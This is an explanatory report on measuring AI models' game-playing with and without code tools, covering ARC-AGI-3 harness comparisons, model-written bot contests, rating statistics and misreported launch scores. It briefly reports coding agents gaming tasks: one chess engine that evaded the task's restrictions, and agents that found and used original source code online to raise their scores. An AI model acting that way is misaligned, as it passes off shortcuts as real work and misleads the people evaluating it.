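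Running Agentica without the benchmark-specific advice would show how much that advice affected its score. The nearest evidence comes from Fox and colleagues, who tested PRO-LONG with the same model. It scored 42.4% with a single agent and a prompt of about 30 lines. Symbolica's system used one agent to direct four others (Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver), and its result rises to 39.0% under the newer scoring rules. Opus 4.6 can evidently reach about 40% without this division of labour.

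PRO-LONG's short prompt also contains human knowledge. The agent learns from it which key means up or down, that a rising score means a completed level, and that most games have a step limit or timer. The prompt also includes advice to look for connected shapes and work out which are the player, the walls and the goals. The official system prompt contains none of these hints. The base coding agent receives the same hints as PRO-LONG, so they can't explain the 18-point gain from the log. They could explain part of the difference between either agent's score and an official score, but nobody has measured how much.

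*ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes The Duck, a system from Tufa Labs that won the first stage of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, which plays by writing Python. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it improvised. One possible reason is that a ready-made tool builds in a guess about what matters on the board, and a small model may follow that guess when it is wrong.

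ARC Prize's summary doesn't include scores with and without these tools, and The Duck still has some, including one for zooming in on parts of the board, so the finding is about adding more tools, not about having none. The competition is stronger evidence than the public results in another way, because it ranks systems on hidden games that their builders can't study. But The Duck's win doesn't prove that writing code is the better approach, because the second- and third-placed systems, which chose their actions directly instead of writing code, also used a different model, Gemma-4-31B.

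Agents can also get prior knowledge from memory that no person wrote. Agno lists a score of 96.42% on the public games for Gemini 3.7 Flash when it started with manuals from GPT-5.6, and 96.15% for GPT-5.6 Sol starting without manuals. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an agent that scored 63.1% and carries what it learns from one game to the next. Scores from agents that start with such knowledge don't measure how well a model learns a game it knows nothing about, and they aren't comparable with results from agents that start each game with an empty workspace.

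### What Astra achieved without declared code

Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort on the semi-private games in the Provider Adapter harness, with no code execution declared. Strands Agents writes that Astra needed a custom harness for its near-perfect result, but the Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI offers its customers. Unless a tool ran unseen on OpenAI's servers, Astra can learn and play nearly all these games efficiently without an interpreter, so a perfect score from a coding agent is no longer evidence that the games require code.

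Astra seems to do in text some of what its programs did in PRO-LONG. One of the notes it carried forward in the Standard harness reads `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`. This records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way the player is facing. A program modelling the game would store facts like these as variables. ARC Prize observes that once leading models understand a game's rules, they generally finish levels with about as few actions as people. If so, the hard part is finding the rules. Code can help a model test a rule against past boards, but the model still has to think of the rule.

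Earlier models may still have gained a lot from code. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's memory settings and no tools that OpenAI mentions. On the same games, it scored 92.34% at extra high effort and 95.97% at maximum in Rodionov's agent that kept only a written description, which also gave it a shell and Python. The gap is more than 50 points, even though the lower-scoring setup already had good memory. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, because Rodionov's prompts also told the model to keep a description of the game, its files lasted from turn to turn, and the reasoning effort may have differed. But unless those differences account for nearly all of the gap, an interpreter helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than it could help Astra, which has almost no room left to improve.

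The same harness may account for a large share of one model's score and almost none of its successor's, so the gain from code with GPT-5.5 can't be subtracted from a result with Opus 5 or Astra. Astra's result without declared code is also better evidence for comparing models with people than a coding agent's 100% on the public games. The people had no interpreter either, and Astra could not have studied the semi-private games in advance unless they had leaked.

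## Running contests between programs that models write

When a model submits a program to play for it, the program makes every move, so nobody has to work out whether the model or a tool chose a particular one. The score measures how well the program plays, and the contest tests how well a model can program, design a strategy and learn from results. An organiser still has to find out how much of the program is the model's own work, because it may contain remembered code or a search routine that people supplied. The program's strength may also depend on how much practice the model had.

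### Revising a program between rounds

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had eight models write programs for six games, including poker, the tank battle RoboCode, and Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. A tournament between two models lasts 15 rounds. Each model starts with documentation and example bots and can't see its opponent's code. In each round, both models have up to 30 turns to edit their code with shell commands. The programs then play each other, and the harness copies the match logs into both models' folders. The models keep no other memory of earlier rounds unless they write notes. A program that doesn't run loses the round, and the model that wins more rounds wins the tournament.

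Each pair of models played ten tournaments in each game, 1,680 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest Elo rating, 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. Qwen3 Coder was last with 952. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date, but the older models' mistakes are still worth looking for. Yang, Lieret and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the models' work and checked its judgements against human ones on 100 runs. Every model except the two Claude models made edits unsupported by its logs or tests in more than 65% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 did so in about a fifth.

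Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds immediately after a loss. The paper takes this as a sign that models adapt poorly. But a model loses more often to strong opponents and faces the same opponent in the next round, so its win rate after a loss would be lower even if it adapted well. A fairer comparison would use its usual win rate against that opponent.

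The researchers also ranked human-written programs in a ladder for each game, with 58 programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. A model moves up by beating each program within seven rounds. GPT-5 mini climbed furthest, to 57th and 260th place, and no model reached the top. Yet GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models in the main tournament. One reason may be that the human programs never change, while rival models in the tournament keep revising theirs. The ladder also counts only the best of five runs, which favours a model with uneven results.

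*CATArena*, by Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), lets models study their rivals' programs. It uses Gomoku (five in a row), Texas hold'em, chess and bridge. Each model receives the game's code and a sample player and writes a first program. After every tournament it gets all the other models' programs and the match logs, and it revises its own program three times. The contest scores the first program and the later learning separately. If *G*ₙ is the average score of a model's version from round *n* against every other version of every model's program, then

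learning = average of *G*₂, *G*₃ and *G*₄, minus *G*₁.

All versions face nearly the same opponents, so a negative learning score means that the revisions made the program worse, not that its rivals improved. Revisions often made programs worse. Of six models tested in the same simple agent software, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the best first programs, with an average rank of 1.25, but its later Gomoku programs scored 0.447 lower than its first. In chess, the learning score was negative for five of the six models and zero for the other. In hold'em, it was positive for five of the six, possibly because good poker strategies were easier to copy.

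Seeing a rival's code doesn't necessarily help a model win, though. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues showed three models their opponents' Core War programs, GPT-5 looked at them in only 12.8% of rounds, and its share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked in 99.3% of rounds, and its share fell by 1.8 points.

*CATArena* also compared programs with direct play. In the same chess endgames, a model choosing its moves in text often chose different moves from the program it had written. A contest between programs is therefore a poor substitute for a test of text-only play.

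### Playing with a finished program

In *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026), 18 models wrote Python programs for nine games, from Sudoku and Connect Four to limit hold'em. The models could not learn from earlier matches. The prompt gives the rules, the data formats and the required interface. Each program goes through a set of tests before it can play, and the model has up to three attempts to repair it. The program then has 45 seconds per decision and no network access. The harness supplies the legal moves, so the contest doesn't test whether a model can write code to determine them.

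In *ProxyWar*, each model wrote five programs per game, and its programs played more than 10,000 matches. *ProxyWar* rates the programs with TrueSkill, which estimates a player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. It ranks them by the estimate minus three standard deviations, so a program needs consistent evidence of strength to rank highly.

The share of tests that a model's first attempt passed correlated only weakly with its rank (0.23). DeepSeek-R1 won 39.6% of its matches and Qwen2.5-Coder 13.4%, although Peng and colleagues note that the two may score similarly on ordinary programming tests. A correct program can also lose because it is slow. In Sudoku, GPT-4.1 wrote a sophisticated search that chose the most constrained cells first, but it ran almost 28 times slower than DeepSeek-R1's simple trial and error and did worse in the tournament.

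The ranking also depends on the score used. Averaging the published ranks over the nine games puts Claude 4 Sonnet first, with an average rank of 5.2, but its win rate of 31.2% is only joint seventh. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their order is weak evidence of how today's models would rank.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from StarCraft: Brood War, a game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models one hour each to write a bot in C++. Each model starts with a bot that only gathers resources, the source code of three demo bots, and libraries for simulating combat and analysing maps. It can compile its bot, play practice games and read reports on them. Its entry is whatever is in its folder when the hour ends.

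Each model writes five bots, one per run. Each bot plays 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, ten competitive human-written bots and the three demo bots, for 234 games in all. A model's score is the average win rate of its five bots. GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second, at just over a tenth of Astra's cost per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed, with scores between 37 and 39.

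GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, so models have plenty of room to improve, unlike in a solved game. But the model had only an hour, while human programmers can work on a bot for as long as they like, so the result doesn't show how good a bot the model could write in a week.

| Contest | What the model receives | Limits on the model or program | Opponents | Score |
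|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeClash | Starter code, documentation, logs of its matches | 15 rounds of up to 30 turns | Seven other models' programs | Elo rating |
| CATArena | Game code and a sample player, then all rivals' programs and logs | Four rounds | Four or five other entrants' programs | Separate scores for first program, learning and altered rules |
| ProxyWar | Rules, interface, legal moves during play | Three repairs, 45 seconds per decision | 17 other models' programs | TrueSkill rank and win rate |
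| StarSkirmish v0.2 | Basic bot, three demo bots, two libraries | One hour | Ten human-written bots and three demo bots | Average win rate |

### When people supply the search

In a hybrid design, the model writes the game's rules as a program, called a code world model, and people supply the algorithm that chooses the moves. The model receives the rules in advance, whereas agents in ARC-AGI-3 write similar programs while still discovering the rules.

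Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of each game and records of five games. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move, and determine whether the game is over and who has won. The harness compared the functions' output with the records and returned any errors to the model until the program passed every test or the model reached its limit of about 500 calls.

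A standard algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, then played the game using the rules the model had written. It simulates many possible continuations from the current position, trying moves more often if they have done well so far. The Google DeepMind researchers ran 1,000 simulations before each move. In card games with hidden information, the model also wrote a function to guess which cards the other player could hold.

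The hybrid played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly and had the same rules and records. The hybrid did at least as well as the direct player in nine of ten games. The exception was Hand of war, a card game and one of four games invented for the study.

| Game | Hybrid's wins in 200 games | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| Generalised chess (invented) | 200 | 189 |
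| Connect Four | 200 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5, with 195 draws | 0 |

A player forfeits if it attempts an illegal move or fails to give a valid one in time, and the harness doesn't provide a list of legal moves. All the backgammon wins and nearly all those in generalised chess came from forfeits, so they don't show that the hybrid planned better. Providing the list might have changed both results completely. The results in Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are much better evidence of stronger play.

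The forfeits also explain the hybrid's win over the direct player in gin rummy. It won mainly because the direct player forfeited at least 99% of the games. But the hybrid forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent that used the same search with the correct rules, because the model hadn't managed to write the game's complicated scoring as code.

The opponent that uses the correct rules is a useful fixed baseline. In Connect Four, the hybrid won 97 of 200 games against it, so the model's version of the rules was about as good as the original. The model translated the rules correctly, and the search algorithm did the planning.

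Lehrach and colleagues also trained a small neural network to play inside the rules programs without searching ahead during the match. In Connect Four, it won 94 of 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost all 200 against the version with tree search. That version's perfect record against Gemini therefore depended heavily on an algorithm that the model didn't write.

This makes the hybrid a poor way to rank models in easy games. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once the rules program is correct, a standard search can play the game without further training. Any two models that translate Connect Four correctly therefore produce equally strong players. Models can still differ in games with difficult rules and in the parts that need some judgement. For example, Lehrach and colleagues had the model write formulas for judging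 positions, but these helped in only two of the ten games.

Even a rules program that passes all its tests may be wrong. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* repeated the Connect Four comparison with newer models, and the hybrid won 29 games to 1. It then examined a small board game with an added tie-break rule, which decided 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of well-played ones. A program without this rule won 40.4% of its games against the same search with the correct rules, when an even match would have given it 49.5%. If a rule comes up in a share *r* of random games, the expected loss from leaving it out and not noticing is

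cost of the missing rule × (1 − *r*)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of random games used as tests. With five test games, there is an 88% chance that none of them reveals the tie-break. With 100, the chance is about 8%, and the expected loss falls from 8 percentage points to less than one. Playing against the correct rules is a more direct check.

The same idea works when models write the whole program. An organiser can enter the starter code unchanged, or write the simplest program that can play using the supplied libraries. StarSkirmish does part of this by including its demo bots among the opponents. If a model's bot can't beat the demo bot it started from, the model's changes added little.

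### Recalled programs

A model that writes a chess engine has probably seen the code of many others in training. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) checked for copying in engines that Claude Code and Codex wrote in 17 programming languages. They examined each engine's package dependencies and looked for chess libraries imported by its core, distinctive constants and function names from well-known engines, and statements in the transcripts such as "ported from".

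The audit classed 27 of the 29 main engines as written from scratch. Of the remaining two, one took its board and legal moves from a library but had its own search and evaluation, and the other, written in CSS and HTML, had evaded the task's restrictions. An organiser can run the same four checks on contest entries, using the code of published bots for that game.

These checks can find copied code but not remembered ideas. Acher and Jézéquel compared how 26 engines handle quiescence search, which follows captures to the end so that the program doesn't judge a position in the middle of an exchange. All 26 used the same five basic steps, yet three that they examined closely, written in different languages, shared no more than 10% of their vocabulary. The models had evidently learned a standard method and written new code for it, which is good programming but isn't evidence that they can invent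 a strategy.

Altered rules test this better. *CATArena* has a version of each game with changed rules, such as hold'em with some cards removed and some hand rankings swapped. In ordinary hold'em, Claude 4 Sonnet's first program scored 0.58 and GPT-5's scored 0.16. Under the altered rules, the scores were 0.13 and 0.87. Claude 4 Sonnet may have relied more on familiar poker strategy, but the six models' scores in each hold'em tournament add up to one, so its score could also have fallen just because another model's program improved. A baseline program, adapted by hand to both sets of rules, would show whether Claude 4 Sonnet's program was weaker under the altered rules or its opponents' programs were stronger.

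Models may also download a solution. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), five coding agents worked on tasks taken from public software projects, once with internet access and once without. With access, four found the original source code and scored higher than in their offline runs. StarSkirmish prevents this by turning off web search and blocking other internet access. Models can still use what they learned in training, so organisers need the other checks as well.

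### Practice budgets

In StarSkirmish, the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing these bots early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Three of the lower-scoring models rarely or never played them. Claude Fable 5.1 was the exception: it scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

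This is a correlation across only nine models, so it doesn't show that practice caused the higher scores. Models that are better at programming may also be better at choosing practice opponents. An organiser could test this by running the same model many times and randomly assigning it strong or weak practice opponents, with the number of games held equal.

The same 13 bots are used for practice and for scoring. A model can therefore tune its bot to how these particular bots play, which may explain some of the benefit of practising against the strongest ones. Using a few strong bots only for scoring would show how much of the improvement carries over to new opponents.

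Under a one-hour limit, a model that generates text quickly can fit in more edits and practice games than a slower one. *CodeClash* limits turns instead, but a single turn can run a long script. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues take models through a fixed five-stage process of refining a poker bot. Each of these limits favours some models over others, so an organiser should also record each model's practice games, tokens and processor time, and rerun a few models with double the allowance to check whether the ranking changes with the budget.

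Models also have to judge whether practice has helped. The coding agents in Acher and Jézéquel's study overestimated their chess engines by about 200 to 1,100 Elo points because they tested them in too few games, with too little time per move. After 20 games between equal players, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 22 percentage points. A model that relies on so few games can easily keep a harmful change or stop improving too soon. An organiser who doesn't want to test this skill can have the harness play several hundred games and report the result.

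Chance affects the final entries as well. The best and worst of Gemini 4 Argon's five StarCraft bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for GPT-6 Astra's and 8 for Claude Opus 5.5's. With only one bot per model, the three models that scored between 37 and 39 could have finished in any order.

### Agent software

The first version of *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) ran ten models in one shared harness at high reasoning effort. Version 0.2 runs each model in its own company's coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, at the highest effort available.

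GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly tied for first place in version 0.1. In version 0.2, GPT-6 Astra clearly led, and Claude Opus 5.5 was in the group behind GPT-6.1 Sol. These results don't show that Codex caused the difference, because the reasoning effort, the opponents and the scoring method also changed. As with ARC Prize's two harnesses, version 0.1 comes closer to comparing the models themselves, while version 0.2 compares combinations of model and software.

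Results from earlier contests differ on how much the software matters. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues replaced their simple harness with one that had more tools, three models moved by at most two places on the human ladders. This is the most direct test, but the two harnesses are closely related. In *CATArena*, six models used a simple harness, and the average ranks of their first programs ranged from 1.25 to 5.75. When the best of these agents competed with four commercial coding agents, the average ranks were closer together, from 2.25 to 3.50. Better software may have narrowed the gap, but the two groups also had different members.

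LLM Skirmish (2026), an earlier contest in a different strategy game, shows how hard it can be to explain a bad result. Gemini 3 Pro won 70% of its games with first-round programs and 15% with later ones, while the other four models improved between the first round and the last. Gemini had read more of the earlier match results into its context than any other model. The organisers couldn't tell whether it had handled this information badly or the shared harness didn't suit it. Running it again in Google's own coding agent, with the same logs, would have helped them distinguish between the two.

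StarSkirmish could do the same with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which took part in both versions. Running each model in the shared harness and in its company's own, with everything else as in version 0.2, would show how much each gains from its company's harness. Until then, the safest comparisons in version 0.2 are between models from the same company, such as the four Claude models, because they use the same software.

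## Rating and reporting combinations of model and tools

In StarSkirmish v0.2, the entry called GPT-6 Astra is that model working in Codex at the highest effort available, but people who quote the result may mention only the model. Before calculating each rating, an organiser has to decide whether it applies to the model alone or to the combination of model, tools and effort setting. The organiser then has to publish enough detail for others to quote the rating correctly.

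### From results to ratings

Game Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of paired games. It gives each player *i* a strength γᵢ, a positive number, and predicts that

Pr(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

A player with strength 3 should therefore beat a player with strength 1 in 75% of games. Draws count as half a win. To find the strengths, a program starts with all players equal and adjusts them until each player's actual points match the prediction for the games it played:

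points of *i* = sum over all opponents *j* of *N*ᵢⱼ × γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ),

where *N*ᵢⱼ is the number of games between *i* and *j*. The Elo scale puts the strengths into a more convenient form, *R*ᵢ = 400 log₁₀ γᵢ, so that

Pr(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

The higher-rated player should take 64% of the points if the rating gap is 100, 76% if it is 200 and 91% if it is 400. Multiplying every player's strength by ten would not change these predictions, so only differences between ratings matter, and the organiser chooses where to put zero.

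### Why each combination needs its own entry

Suppose two models play chess against each other, sometimes in text and sometimes with a code interpreter. The ratings in this example are invented.

| | Text-only | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 1000 | 1500 | 500 |
| **Model B** | 1100 | 1450 | 350 |

Model B should take 64% of the points in text, but model A should take 57% with tools.

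If the organiser merges games with and without tools into one rating per model, the result depends on the share of games that allow tools, even though the models stay the same. With equal numbers of each, model B leads by about 24 points. If three-quarters of the games allow tools, model A leads by about 13. Readers can't tell from either figure that B leads without tools and A leads with them.

Four separate entries avoid this, but they need games that connect them. If the text-only versions play only each other, and the versions with tools do the same, the results can't show that tools added 500 points to model A's rating. The organiser could have model A with tools play model A without them. But the version with tools should take about 95% of the points, and each game would provide only about a fifth as much information as an even one. It is more efficient to have all four versions play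 a range of fixed opponents, including some rated between the text-only versions and the versions with tools.

An entry's name should also include the harness. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 67 and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code at 70 in its coding index. The names show that the three-point gap is between two combinations of model and harness.

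### How Game Arena rates its models

Game Arena's November 2026 ratings address several problems that a benchmark with tools would share, including the advantage of moving first. Plomecka and colleagues report that the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games of Dark Hex. Where seat or colour could matter, the platform plays each match twice with the same random seed and the seats swapped, so each model plays the same deal or starting position from both sides.

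Some games also have many more matches than others. Poker has 29,932 and chess has 8,838, so poker would count more than three times as much as chess if all matches counted equally. To make each game count equally, the organisers weight each match by one divided by the number of matches in that game.

The number of matches differs partly because the organisers set limits that vary by game and partly because a scheduler selects which matches are worth playing. In most games, a pair of models can play up to 40 matches. Once confidence about which model is stronger exceeds 95%, the scheduler starts to reduce the number remaining. This cut the number of matches by 62%.

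A rule like this is better for ranking than for measuring how much a tool helps. Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which every pair had played 40 games. The scheduler recovered the order better than the same number of games spread evenly, but its ratings were slightly further from those of the full tournament, with a typical error of 36 Elo points against 34 for the even spread. In a tool comparison, it may be obvious after a few games that the tool helps, but the organiser should keep running games until the estimate of the gain is precise enough.

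An equal-weight average can also hide large differences between games. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall but last of the 39 models in Dots and Boxes. In the platform's first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had overall ratings less than four points apart, but Sol won all eight of their chess games and Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 matches across four other board games. Since code helps far more in some games than in others, an entry with tools needs a rating for each game as well as an average.

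### What happened after a harness update

The eight models that Game Arena re-entered under an updated harness, beginning on 28 September 2026, all gained.

| Model | Rating before | Rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6 | 146.9 | +101.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 94.9 | +94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.9 | 178.2 | +81.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 100.3 | +76.4 |
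| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 144.2 | 201.4 | +57.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8 | 122.4 | +53.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 161.0 | 201.4 | +40.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 60.3 | 80.9 | +20.6 |

The organisers kept the average rating of the 15 unchanged submissions fixed so that the two releases could be compared. The individual ratings of these 15 changed by between −27.0 and +19.2 points. Two of the 105 pairs among them swapped places, compared with 34 of the 253 pairs among all 23 models from the first release. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was 81 points behind Claude Sonnet 5 in the first release and is 13 points ahead in the second.

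The new harness probably doesn't account for all of these gains. Sixteen new models joined between the releases, and the ratings of the unchanged submissions moved closer together. GPT-5.5, the highest of them, lost 27 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, the lowest, gained 19. Grok 4.3 started about level with GPT-5.4 mini and gained about as much, so the new harness may not have helped it. But most of the Claude gains are much too large for this shift to explain.

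Plomecka and colleagues don't say what the update changed. It could have been the prompt, the handling of badly formatted replies, the memory or something else, and a reader judging how well the models play would interpret each change differently. A short list of changes with each harness version would solve this.

The new submissions replaced the old ones on the leaderboard. That is reasonable if the update fixed faults in the old harness. But if the update added a code interpreter, both entries should stay, because the text-only score still measures how well the model plays without the tool.

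### How many games a comparison needs

A score from a limited number of games has a margin of error. For a player whose true score is *p*, and who plays *n* games without draws, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a system scores 50% over 40 games, the 95% margin of error is 15.5 percentage points, so its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 34.5% to 65.5%. Near 50%, one percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, which makes the margin roughly 108 Elo. The full formula gives 111, because each percentage point is worth more Elo further from 50%.

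The gain from a tool is the difference between two scores, each with its own chance error. These errors partly cancel and partly add up, so the gain's margin of error is √2 times that of a single score. Comparing the gains of two models involves four scores, so the margin of error is twice that of a single score.

| Games per combination | One score | Same, in Elo | Gain from a tool | Difference between two gains |
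|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 points | ±108 | ±21.9 points | ±31.0 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±68 | ±13.9 | ±19.6 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±34 | ±6.9 | ±9.8 |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 | ±17 | ±3.5 | ±4.9 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. To measure the difference between two gains as precisely as a single score from 40 games, the organiser therefore needs 160 games for each of the four combinations, or 640 in all.

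In the invented example, tools add 150 Elo points more to model A than to model B. With 40 games per combination against evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 215 points, so the result could easily be chance. If the true difference is 150 points, the organiser would need about 170 games per combination for an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

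The reversal is also hard to establish because model A leads model B by only 50 points with tools. Having the same 80% chance of detecting that lead would take about 375 games between the two.

Draws make these margins smaller because the score for a draw is closer to the average than the score for a win or a loss. If half the games between equal players end in draws, the 40-game margin falls from 15.5 to 11 points. Replaying the same deal with seats swapped also reduces the margin. When Plomecka and colleagues treated each pair of mirrored matches as a unit, the intervals became about 12% narrower in Bargaining and 10% narrower in poker.

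Their earlier chess tournament shows how uncertain a ranking can remain after many games. Each of the 18 models played 680 games. The top two finished 6.7 Elo points apart, with a 95% interval from −62 to +67, so the tournament couldn't determine which was better. Many of the games were against much weaker or stronger opponents and gave little information about how the top two compared.

### The Astra comparison that went wrong

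The best-known reporting mistake of 2026 in this area came from comparing scores from two different harnesses, and more games would not have prevented it. The results table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter harness and the other two from the Standard harness. According to a footnote, Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness, "which changes two settings". The footnote doesn't name the settings or give Astra's score without them.

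Others repeated the numbers without the footnote. In its launch coverage on 4 September, the technology news site TNW (2026) reported that Astra scored 99.9% on a benchmark "where its predecessor scored just 7.8%". Two days later, it published an article explaining the mistake. The article said that the comparison "ran widely, and it ran here", and that TNW's own follow-up on human parity had the same fault. It said the benchmark supports a comparison of 62.7% with 7.8%.

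ARC Prize published both Astra scores on launch day, and Buntz (2026) reported them the same day in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses.

A second fair comparison would run both models in OpenAI's harness. The Hacker News user intenex quoted OpenAI's scorecard as giving an estimate of about 30% for Sol in that harness. This is plausible given the results on the public games, where OpenAI raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two settings. On the semi-private games, the same rise in points would take Sol from 7.8% to about 33%, and the same ratio would take it to about 22%.

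Astra's lead over Sol is therefore 55 points in the Standard harness and probably 67 to 77 in OpenAI's. Astra is far better than Sol either way, but the widely shared figure of 92 points overstates the improvement because it compares scores from different harnesses.

The usual pairing of Astra's 62.7% with its 99.9% also mixes effort levels, since the first score is at maximum effort and the second is at high effort. At high effort, ARC Prize's Standard score for Astra is 54.8%. OpenAI's launch table doesn't show effort levels because it lists each model's best score at any level.

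Published numbers can also change. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that the company had changed five numbers. One was Sol's score on a hacking benchmark, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

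Leaderboard operators also need to keep their notes up to date. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. All 12 Astra runs cost more, so a reader who relied on the note would not expect to find any of them there.

### A report entry

The example below describes model A from the invented chess ratings. All its details are invented too.

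| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Model A, high effort, with Python |
| Rating | 1500 (95% interval 1454 to 1546); 285 points from 400 games |
| Matching score without tools | 1000 (954 to 1046); 115 points from 400 games |
| Model version | Snapshot of 3 November 2026, through the provider's API |
| Reasoning effort | High, with at most 60,000 tokens per move |
| Harness version | 2.1, code public; shows the position in FEN, all legal moves and all earlier moves; three retries |
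| Tools | Python interpreter, at most ten calls per move; no provider tools requested |
| Libraries | Standard library and python-chess; no engine, opening book or endgame tables; sandbox image public |
| Network | Blocked outside the sandbox and tested before each run |
| Time limit | Ten seconds of processor time per move, on one core |
| Retained memory | Reasoning and files kept during a game and deleted after it |
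| Cost | $920 with tools and $1,460 without, at retail prices on the test date; token counts published |
| Game set | 200 openings, each played as White and as Black, against eight fixed engine settings rated 800 to 1700 |
| Logs | All prompts, replies, code, outputs and moves; three games replayed after sandbox failures |
| Revisions | Published 1 December 2026; none since |

The version without tools uses the same model snapshot, effort, harness, openings and opponents. It is also given the legal moves and can keep text files of the same total size, but it can't run code. The 500-point gain, with a margin of about 65, therefore comes from having Python, whether the model uses it to search, check its moves or organise its notes. Measuring the execution gap would instead require the model to trace its own programs in text.

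Each rating has a margin of 46 Elo points, wider than the 34 points for 400 games in the earlier table. Some of the games are lopsided because the eight opponents cover a wide range of strength, so that both versions can play the same ones. Publishing the result of every game would let another researcher recalculate the ratings or leave out an opponent.

Reports should give token counts as well as cost, because prices change. Cost can matter more to a reader than a small difference in rating. In Game Arena, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are five points apart and their intervals overlap, but GPT-5.5 costs about ten times as much per turn.

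The logs matter most when somebody questions a result. ARC Prize publishes replays that show every action a model took in each ARC-AGI-3 game. For an entry with tools, a replay should also include the code and its output at each move, so that readers can check whether the model used the code to search or to look something up, or ignored its output.

Few people will repeat all 15 rows, so the organiser should also supply a short version for headlines and charts, such as "Model A, high effort: 1500 with Python, 1000 without". For Astra, this would have been "GPT-6 Astra, high effort: 99.9% with Provider Adapter, 54.8% with Standard".
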